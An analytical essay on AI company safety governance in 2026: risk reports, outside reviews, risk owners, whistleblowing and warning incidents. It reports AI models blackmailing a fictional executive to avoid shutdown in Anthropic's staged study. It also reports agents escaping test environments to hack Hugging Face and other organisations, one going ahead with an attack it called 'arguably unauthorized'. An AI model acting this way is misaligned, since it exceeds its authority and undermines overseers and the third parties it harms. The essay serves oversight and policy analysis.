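Anthropic clearly met its goal on filters, though it had been only moderately confident that it could do better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It compared its automated system with the bounty's best entries on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had stated the test in advance.

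One of the security projects was to build a small research environment isolated from outside networks. In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security included in the goal. The project suggests that a modest goal can keep people working on a problem that looks too hard to solve.

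Anthropic did worse on the constitution goal, the only one in the roadmap's alignment category. It had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, but admitted in October that it had tested them less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

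Dropping a redundant check can be a good use of staff time, but people also tend to relax after a run of uneventful results, and this check looked only for egregious problems that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline and did not replace it while it considered which alignment goals are most effective. That left the roadmap with dated goals for security, misuse and policy but none specifically for alignment, where progress is hardest to define. The roadmap's goal of monitoring all internal AI development should still help staff catch a misbehaving model.

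Anthropic also added two policy goals in October. One is to do one of two things by 15 January 2027: publish options for governments that want to control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. This partly provides the stronger push for regulation that Williams and Freund wanted.

### What the second risk report disclosed

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, just under six months after the first. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. An assessor under the old policy might have hesitated to raise an estimate, so the increase is mild evidence for Karnofsky's point about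 honesty. The new rating did not require Anthropic to do anything burdensome, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

A more embarrassing disclosure was that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its biological-weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters date from May 2025 and the report covers events up to 15 July 2026, so the lapse must have been under way when Anthropic published its first risk report in February. Expecting to have to explain a change makes staff hesitate only if they notice they are making one.

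In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of risk reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He was less convinced by much of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic argued that if its models were badly misaligned, its monitoring would have shown it. Mowshowitz replied that models had been given unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of the company's own evaluations, and had hacked real websites in three incidents, without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time.

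The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

This is the best test so far of whether goals and reports hold attention between incidents, and the result is poor. Since February, Anthropic's roadmap had included a goal, due by January 2027, of keeping central records of critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour. The company had recognised that it needed to watch its systems more closely, but staff looked at these records only after a rival's accident prompted them to.

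### What outside reviewers found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the new policy existed. In a trial in October 2025, METR asked for more private evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR published a review of the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

METR's most critical review came in May and covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it was small, offered only coarse answer choices and asked questions that people find hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility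 that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for them, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

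The review caught a mistake that Anthropic's internal checks had missed, and showed that the company could be right about a risk for inadequate reasons. But it came out ten weeks after the report, which is too slow to have much effect on a launch, though it can still improve the next assessment. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days when a review is compulsory, which would help.

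So far no review has been compulsory. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer can criticise the company based on secrets that nobody else can check, and that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence needed. These are good reasons to start with trials, but weaker reasons to let Anthropic decide when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, because below that threshold a review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one.

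In July, Anthropic reworded that threshold. The company will not count the acceleration part as met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that progress of this kind will not necessarily speed up further, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself. The new wording also makes compulsory review less likely in such cases.

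This was one of four revisions between April and July. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The July version reduced internal access to fully unredacted reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

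Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps and risk reports, but feared that some would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments. In March 2026, they wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. OpenAI has since published a great deal about the Hugging Face escape and about Astra, but it did so in response to an incident and a threshold rather than on a fixed schedule.

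### What a legal duty adds

Some of what Anthropic does voluntarily now overlaps with the law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for frontier developers to have a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped inform these rules. According to Williams and Freund, California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code requires reports on safety and security, both broadly similar in content to Anthropic's risk reports. The required reports go to officials, so the public may see little of them.

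Unlike a public goal, a legal duty is not something a company can drop when other work seems more urgent. It also binds rivals, which removes the collective-action argument for dropping it. But the laws let companies decide most of what their frameworks say. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The fine is small for the leading companies, but it still gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

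Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal duties. Anthropic says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the measures that matter most, which is reasonable. But compliance staff may look after the legal document while the people building models rarely think about it.

Karnofsky finds that lawmakers are much more willing to require a practice that developers have shown to be feasible. Mowshowitz thinks this counts against the revision, because a company that commits to less gives lawmakers less to copy.

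California's law was already in force in April 2026, when Anthropic's models were getting onto the internet unnoticed. A company can't report an incident it hasn't seen, and it can publish a framework without looking for incidents. A duty to look for them would do more to keep attention on risks. A law could require developers to examine a sample of their test records every quarter and report how many they read and how often a model had crossed a boundary. Staff would then have work to do even in an uneventful quarter, and managers would have figures that could alert them to a problem.

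## Who inside the company speaks for the risk

Even if a law made developers count how often their models crossed a boundary, and managers got a new figure every quarter, somebody would still have to argue that the figure was a reason to delay a launch. Products have plenty of advocates, since customers complain when a model is slow and sales staff pass the complaints on. Victims of a harm that has already happened can sue or talk to a journalist. An unobserved risk has no customers or victims to speak for it, so it needs a risk owner, a person or team who is answerable for it and has a right to be heard before the company makes decisions.

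### Why a company might want an advocate

A company could ask its risk owner to gather and report the evidence both for and against a delay. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed why this can work badly. In their model, a manager cannot see how hard people look for evidence, so she can reward them only according to the decision she makes.

Suppose a company will launch on the planned date by default. Evidence of danger would justify a delay, and evidence of safety would justify launching sooner. If both turn up, they cancel out and the date stays the same. Let *x* be the chance that a search for either kind of evidence finds it, and *K* the effort each search takes.

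A neutral investigator earns a reward *w* if her evidence changes the plan in either direction. Her chance of a reward is *x* if she looks into one question, and 2*x*(1−*x*) if she looks into both, because evidence on one side can cancel evidence on the other. The second search therefore adds only *x*(1−2*x*) to her chance, and she will do it only if *w* is at least *K*/[*x*(1−2*x*)].

The company could instead give each question to its own advocate, who earns a reward only if the decision goes that advocate's way. The decision goes a given advocate's way with probability *x*(1−*x*), so each advocate needs a reward of *K*/[*x*(1−*x*)]. If *x* is 0.3 and *K* is 1, then on average the company pays the neutral investigator 3.5 and the two advocates a total of 2. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no reward will make the neutral investigator look into both questions, because the second search would be at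 least as likely to spoil her first finding as to help.

An AI company already has people pushing to launch, including its product managers and investors, so if its safety staff are neutral, nobody argues the other side.

Advocacy encourages partisanship, because someone rewarded for delays has a reason to keep quiet about reassuring results. In the basic model, advocates cannot invent evidence, but much of the case about an unobserved risk consists of threat models and judgement, which are easier to slant than a test result. Executives who notice the slant may start to discount everything the safety team tells them, including justified warnings. A company can limit this by giving both sides the same data and judging its risk owner on whether the evidence later held up, regardless of the decision.

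### Who can delay a launch

Advocates also need a judge. The three leading developers divide these roles differently.

| Company | Who speaks for the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, advised by in-house experts | The chief executive and the officer together | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing |
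| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Two internal councils | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not stated |

Anthropic's officer has the widest formal powers of any individual. Under the company's policy, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and monitors whether the safety work has enough resources. The officer can presumably delay a launch by withholding approval, but the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

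It is also unclear whether this officer is an advocate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether the officer belongs to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges the decision-makers. An officer who signs off on a launch is acting as a judge rather than an advocate. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior is hard to ignore, but he also had a large stake in the models he was assessing.

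The board and the Trust normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The Trust can also appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. That is a much stronger power than receiving reports, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to an advocate. It can recommend approving a launch, doing more tests or adding protections. The company's leaders can reject its advice or decide without the group. The board committee can reverse their decision or require a different course. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having such a group and 50 per cent for the group's ability to challenge management.

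The group's chair serves for a year. OpenAI told Obsolete that this would balance continuity with fresh perspectives (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Rotation makes a chair less likely to grow used to the company's habits. But a chair who will soon return to another job under the same executives has a reason to be gentle with them.

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, and that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects. The framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed mentions neither council by name. Outsiders cannot tell from that framework who could delay the company's next model, though its internal checks may be strong.

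Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight of risk at only three of the 12 companies they examined. Unlike a safety team, a board committee can overrule a chief executive. But the committee depends on managers for most of what it knows, so it is a poor substitute for somebody who is present when a test produces an odd result.

### One safety team or many

OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face escape, as part of streamlining before a share offering. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological and cyber risk.

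OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, named people are responsible for named risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI had already moved toward spreading safety work across its organization. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the company had divided its preparedness work among several teams after the head of preparedness stepped down. When OpenAI closed its superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

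Companies have good reasons to spread safety work across teams. Safety staff who sit with the people training a model hear about strange behaviour sooner and can change the model while that is still easy. A separate safety team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and colleagues may come to regard safety as that team's problem.

One drawback of spreading the work, as Constantin described it, is that no single team has the whole picture. In June 2026, different groups at OpenAI knew different things about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. A specialist in cyber risk might reasonably treat an unauthorised message board as a detail of a hacking test, while someone responsible for loss of control might stop the test over it. The three subjects the spokesperson listed are the ones OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already tracks. OpenAI also has researchers working on alignment,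 but a risk that falls between subjects can easily have no one responsible for it.

A sensible compromise is to put safety staff in product teams while letting a head of safety decide their pay and promotion. They would then work close to the product without their careers depending on its launch date. OpenAI's arrangement may be like this, since its specialists report to Jain. Outsiders would need to know whether she can delay a launch, whether she sets the specialists' budgets, and whether the number of specialists changed in July.

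The repeated reorganisations may themselves have done some damage. OpenAI reassigned one head of preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by April 2025. Someone may need to follow the same weak evidence for years to track a risk that has not yet happened, and each new head has to learn what the last one was worried about.

### Preoccupation with failure

A risk owner's formal powers are of little use if nobody tells them about problems. An organisation's risk culture is the set of habits that determines whether people report bad news, what the organisation does with it, and how it treats the people who report it.

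The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew their ideas about staying alert to risk from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), they describe one habit these organisations share as a "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and they worry that a long run of success is making them careless.

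Weick and Sutcliffe often describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day, his commanders praised him at a ceremony, which showed the whole crew that he was right to report his mistake, even though the delay was expensive.

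David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. When he left, he called the company's culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy that stop an ordinary human error from becoming a disaster (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices.

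Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of its errors were growing. OpenAI has long defended that method by saying it learns from each release how to make the next one safer, and it had tightened its monitoring and security by the time his essay appeared. Robinson's opinion about how much care was enough deserves weight because his job gave him an unusually broad view of what the company knew before each launch. But outsiders cannot tell from his opinion alone which checks the company hurried, or whether a slower schedule would have changed any decision.

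The comparison with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers also has limits. Carrier crews land planes thousands of times, and many of their rules exist because somebody died, whereas AI companies often work with systems they have not run before. Weick and Sutcliffe also chose organisations that had done well, which introduces the opposite bias from studying disasters. Less reliable organisations may have worried about failure just as much.

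AI developers can still copy the practice of rewarding people who report lapses. Their models produce many small lapses, so staff have plenty to report. According to OpenAI's published account, the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June followed the opposite habit of accepting small anomalies until somebody shows that they matter.

### What a score for risk culture measures

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the Code's examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased. The examples also include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company acting on the reports it receives. These are useful things to measure, but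 the Code offers them as indicators, not requirements, so a company can sign without running a survey.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at Campos's organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and banking. Eight got 10 per cent or less for risk culture. NVIDIA got the highest score, 75 per cent, because it promised to build awareness of risk into daily work, interview engineers about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI got 50 per cent each.

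The scores measure what companies wrote in one public document. Anthropic earned its 50 per cent by requiring regular training in information security, and xAI earned the same score partly by writing that it might survey its employees. Neither commitment shows whether a junior researcher would feel able to interrupt a launch meeting. A company with a short framework would score badly even if its habits were excellent, and one with poor habits could raise its score by adding a paragraph. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to deliver.

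A low score shows that a company has given outsiders little to hold it to. In the wider category of risk governance, the median company scored 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 75 per cent, the largest gap of any category. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit.

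The companies also differed in how far they protected staff who speak up, with Anthropic scoring 90 per cent and OpenAI 25 per cent. OpenAI's score was low because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Within a year, OpenAI was in a public dispute over that protection.

### The October dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

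KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) collects the three researchers' differing accounts of why OpenAI said it fired them. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get IT staff to remove. All three believed the reasons were pretexts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he thought the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

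OpenAI said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information outside their work with an external evaluator as well (NPR, carried by KJZZ). It also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

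Public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. An employer often has legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and a dismissed employee may not know everything the employer found. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a researcher who works closely with outsiders on a sensitive incident has more chances to break a rule about handling information.

How a dismissal affects colleagues depends less on the true reason for it than on what they think the reason was. Suppose a researcher values raising a worry at 1 and, on the same scale, would lose 100 by being dismissed. She will speak up as long as she puts the chance of dismissal below 1 per cent. If three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and she raises her estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent, she will keep quiet, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds in all three cases. People with an uncertain worry about something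 that has not happened are the most likely to be deterred, because they are the least sure that speaking up will do any good.

OpenAI had allowed a good deal of open criticism until then. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. In their letter, the three researchers described the freedom to disagree as part of what had made the company special, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take very little effort, and it would help whichever side is right about the dismissals, because staff would no longer have to guess what is allowed.

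### Researchers and executives in November

By November, the disagreement was mainly about how to respond to the danger, and less about whether anybody had noticed it. Mills reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models to the public and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

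The researchers disagreed among themselves, and some executives agreed with the more worried ones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* therefore oversimplified this as a split between researchers and management. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He kept his job, but he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, so his case is weak evidence that the company tolerates dissent.

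Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a point that both sides of the release debate need to answer. A company that stops releasing its best models loses some of the outsiders who might notice a problem, such as customers and independent testers. Its own staff would then be almost the only people able to warn about the risk.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and they may be more worried than colleagues who did not talk to her. The report is still good evidence that many people who worked on the models had the risks in mind. It is much weaker evidence for some employees' complaint that executives had lost touch with the risks, because an executive who has thought hard about a risk and decided to go ahead can look to someone who disagrees like one who has not thought about it. If executives had to record why they rejected a risk owner's advice, the board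 could more easily tell whether they had answered the argument or ignored it.

### Protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. If an employee shows a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

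SB 53's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so the law would probably not protect a researcher for what they told METR, though it could protect them for raising the same worry with a manager. The requirement of a specific danger can also be hard to meet for risks that nobody has observed. Someone who fears that the next generation of models will be impossible to monitor may have a strong argument but no particular danger to point to yet.

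Anthropic's policy lets staff report a breach anonymously and gives them more than one person to report to, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic says that since early 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

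But the reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, and Anthropic removed the policy's firmest promise in February. Before then, going ahead with a model whose risks were too high would have been a violation that any employee could report. Under the current version, that decision may be a judgement call by the chief executive and the officer, which an employee can dispute but cannot report as a breach. A company that softens its commitments could compensate by opening the same protected channel to anyone who thinks a risk is being neglected, even if no rule covers it.

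## Making the risk visible through demonstrations, rehearsals and real incidents

Even with a protected channel, an employee who thinks the company is neglecting a risk has to persuade somebody that the risk is real, which is hard to do with argument alone. A company can make the risk concrete with a demonstration, in which researchers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. It can also hold a rehearsal, in which staff act as if the harm had happened. Sometimes there is a real warning incident, which does limited harm but shows that a larger harm is possible.

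A demonstration can show that a model will sometimes behave in a certain way, but how often it does so depends heavily on how the researchers design the scenario. A rehearsal tests the company's people and plans, and provides no evidence about how likely the harm is. A warning incident shows that a harm can get past the safeguards in place at the time, though a single case is poor evidence of how often that will happen.

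### A staged case of blackmail

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in about 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 per cent. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

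The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself. The scenario, with an affair and a deadline in the same inbox, also resembled the start of a thriller, and the models had been trained on many thrillers.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them from Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human qualities in their animals. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in studies of AI scheming, including contrived scenarios, too few control conditions, and language that assumed humanlike motives.

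Defenders of such demonstrations reply that they only need to show that a behaviour is possible. Engineers learn from overloading a bridge, even if traffic will never be that heavy. Anthropic's researchers also ran controls of the sort the critics want, such as removing the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

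The defenders are right about what is possible but, as the critics say, a rate of 96 per cent cannot be applied to real offices.

Even a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in an artificial test can do real harm if the test environment is connected to real systems. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, summarises Anthropic's assessment of four cases in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a testing partner had misconfigured the test environments and connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their targets were real.

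In OpenAI's records of the July 2026 escape, an agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went ahead for the sake of its goal. Models in Anthropic's demonstration had similarly acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before attempting it. Other agents in the OpenAI incident refused to take part.

But these agents were trying to complete a hacking test, and nobody was threatening to shut them down. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A company that treated the blackmail study as a forecast would have looked for models protecting themselves, and might have overlooked models that wouldn't give up on a difficult task.

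### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem in a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review. A team holds one when it is about to approve a plan:

1. The leader reminds everybody of the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed disastrously.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
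4. People take turns to read out one reason at a time until they have shared them all.
5. The team chooses the most serious reasons and changes the plan to deal with them.

Before a model launch, the leader of the exercise might ask staff to imagine that the model has been on sale for six months and has helped somebody kill thousands of people, then to explain how it happened. Junior staff write down their explanations before they hear what their managers think. Everyone has been asked to find fault, so nobody looks disloyal for doing it.

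Klein wrote that a 1989 study had found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many guides to pre-mortems repeat the figure, but *Back to the Future*, the study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, did not measure whether people's reasons were correct. It varied whether an event lay in the past or the future, and whether its outcome was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when the outcome was certain. Moving the event into the past made little difference by itself.

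A leader running a pre-mortem should ask the team to imagine that the plan has definitely failed, and should not assume that a longer list of reasons is more accurate. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, students who held a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who reviewed it in other ways. This helps if a team is overconfident, but it could also weaken support for a good plan.

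People in a pre-mortem can list only the failures they can imagine. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In a pre-mortem, staff who underestimated the model would probably have listed milder failures than the one that happened.

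### Rehearsing the response

A tabletop exercise tests what people would do once something has gone wrong. A company can run one in an afternoon:

1. The organisers choose a decision to test, such as who may stop a training run.
2. They write a scenario that unfolds in stages.
3. They bring together the people who would have to act, including those who would be on call at night.
4. A facilitator reveals one new fact at a time and asks each person what they would do and whom they would tell.
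5. An observer notes delays, disagreements and gaps in people's knowledge.
6. The group reviews what happened, and the company gives each problem to a named person with a deadline.

An exercise based on the events of July 2026 might begin with one team noticing that agents are leaving each other notes on an internal server. The server then fails, a different team investigates, and later another company announces a break-in. An observer would check whether the second team learns about the notes. OpenAI's incident leaders did not. The exercise would miss this problem if the organisers invited only the security team.

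An exercise achieves little unless people finish the work it leads to. In July 2004, American officials spent five days planning their response to "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. A House of Representatives inquiry found that the exercise had helped in some ways, including with evacuation by road, but that officials had not acted on all its lessons.

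AI companies can also rehearse with their AI systems. Before OpenAI resumed its most advanced training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The drill produced direct evidence about OpenAI's defences, which a discussion around a table cannot do, but it did not test whether staff would respond well to an alert.

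### What the July escape changed

OpenAI had many warnings before July, including emails from its own staff. Its customer products already used many of the safeguards it needed, but OpenAI left them out of the hacking exercise. After the escape, it built a test to measure how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same exercise. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

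In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan says that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents. Developers can have a good reason to turn safeguards off, since a test of what a model can do is less informative if the model keeps refusing. But they then need much stronger isolation around the model.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. It paused some training, extended its monitoring, and later moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays to research probably cost far more.

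OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI also cited the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. The incident better explains the first halt, which came before the Astra finding of 7 August. The later measures had several causes, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown would have happened without the escape.

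The escape also had a victim that could speak publicly, whereas the earlier warnings had come mostly from people inside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. After that, executives who chose to do nothing would have had to explain themselves to customers, journalists and governments.

Even so, people disagreed about what the incident meant. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Nordqvist pointed out that Anthropic's similar incidents exposed failures in one testing setup and did not show that an AI had escaped all human control.

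### Other companies check their records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, had let its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases and a later one from Google. In September, Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

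OpenAI was also inconsistent about disclosing incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. By late October, though, a broad review of past activity had led OpenAI to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

The Hugging Face incident prompted both Anthropic and OpenAI to search their old records. One warning incident can therefore lead to the discovery of many others, if companies are willing to search and to publish what they find.

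### Amodei's call for slower development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already signed a letter asking governments and companies to pace development together, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

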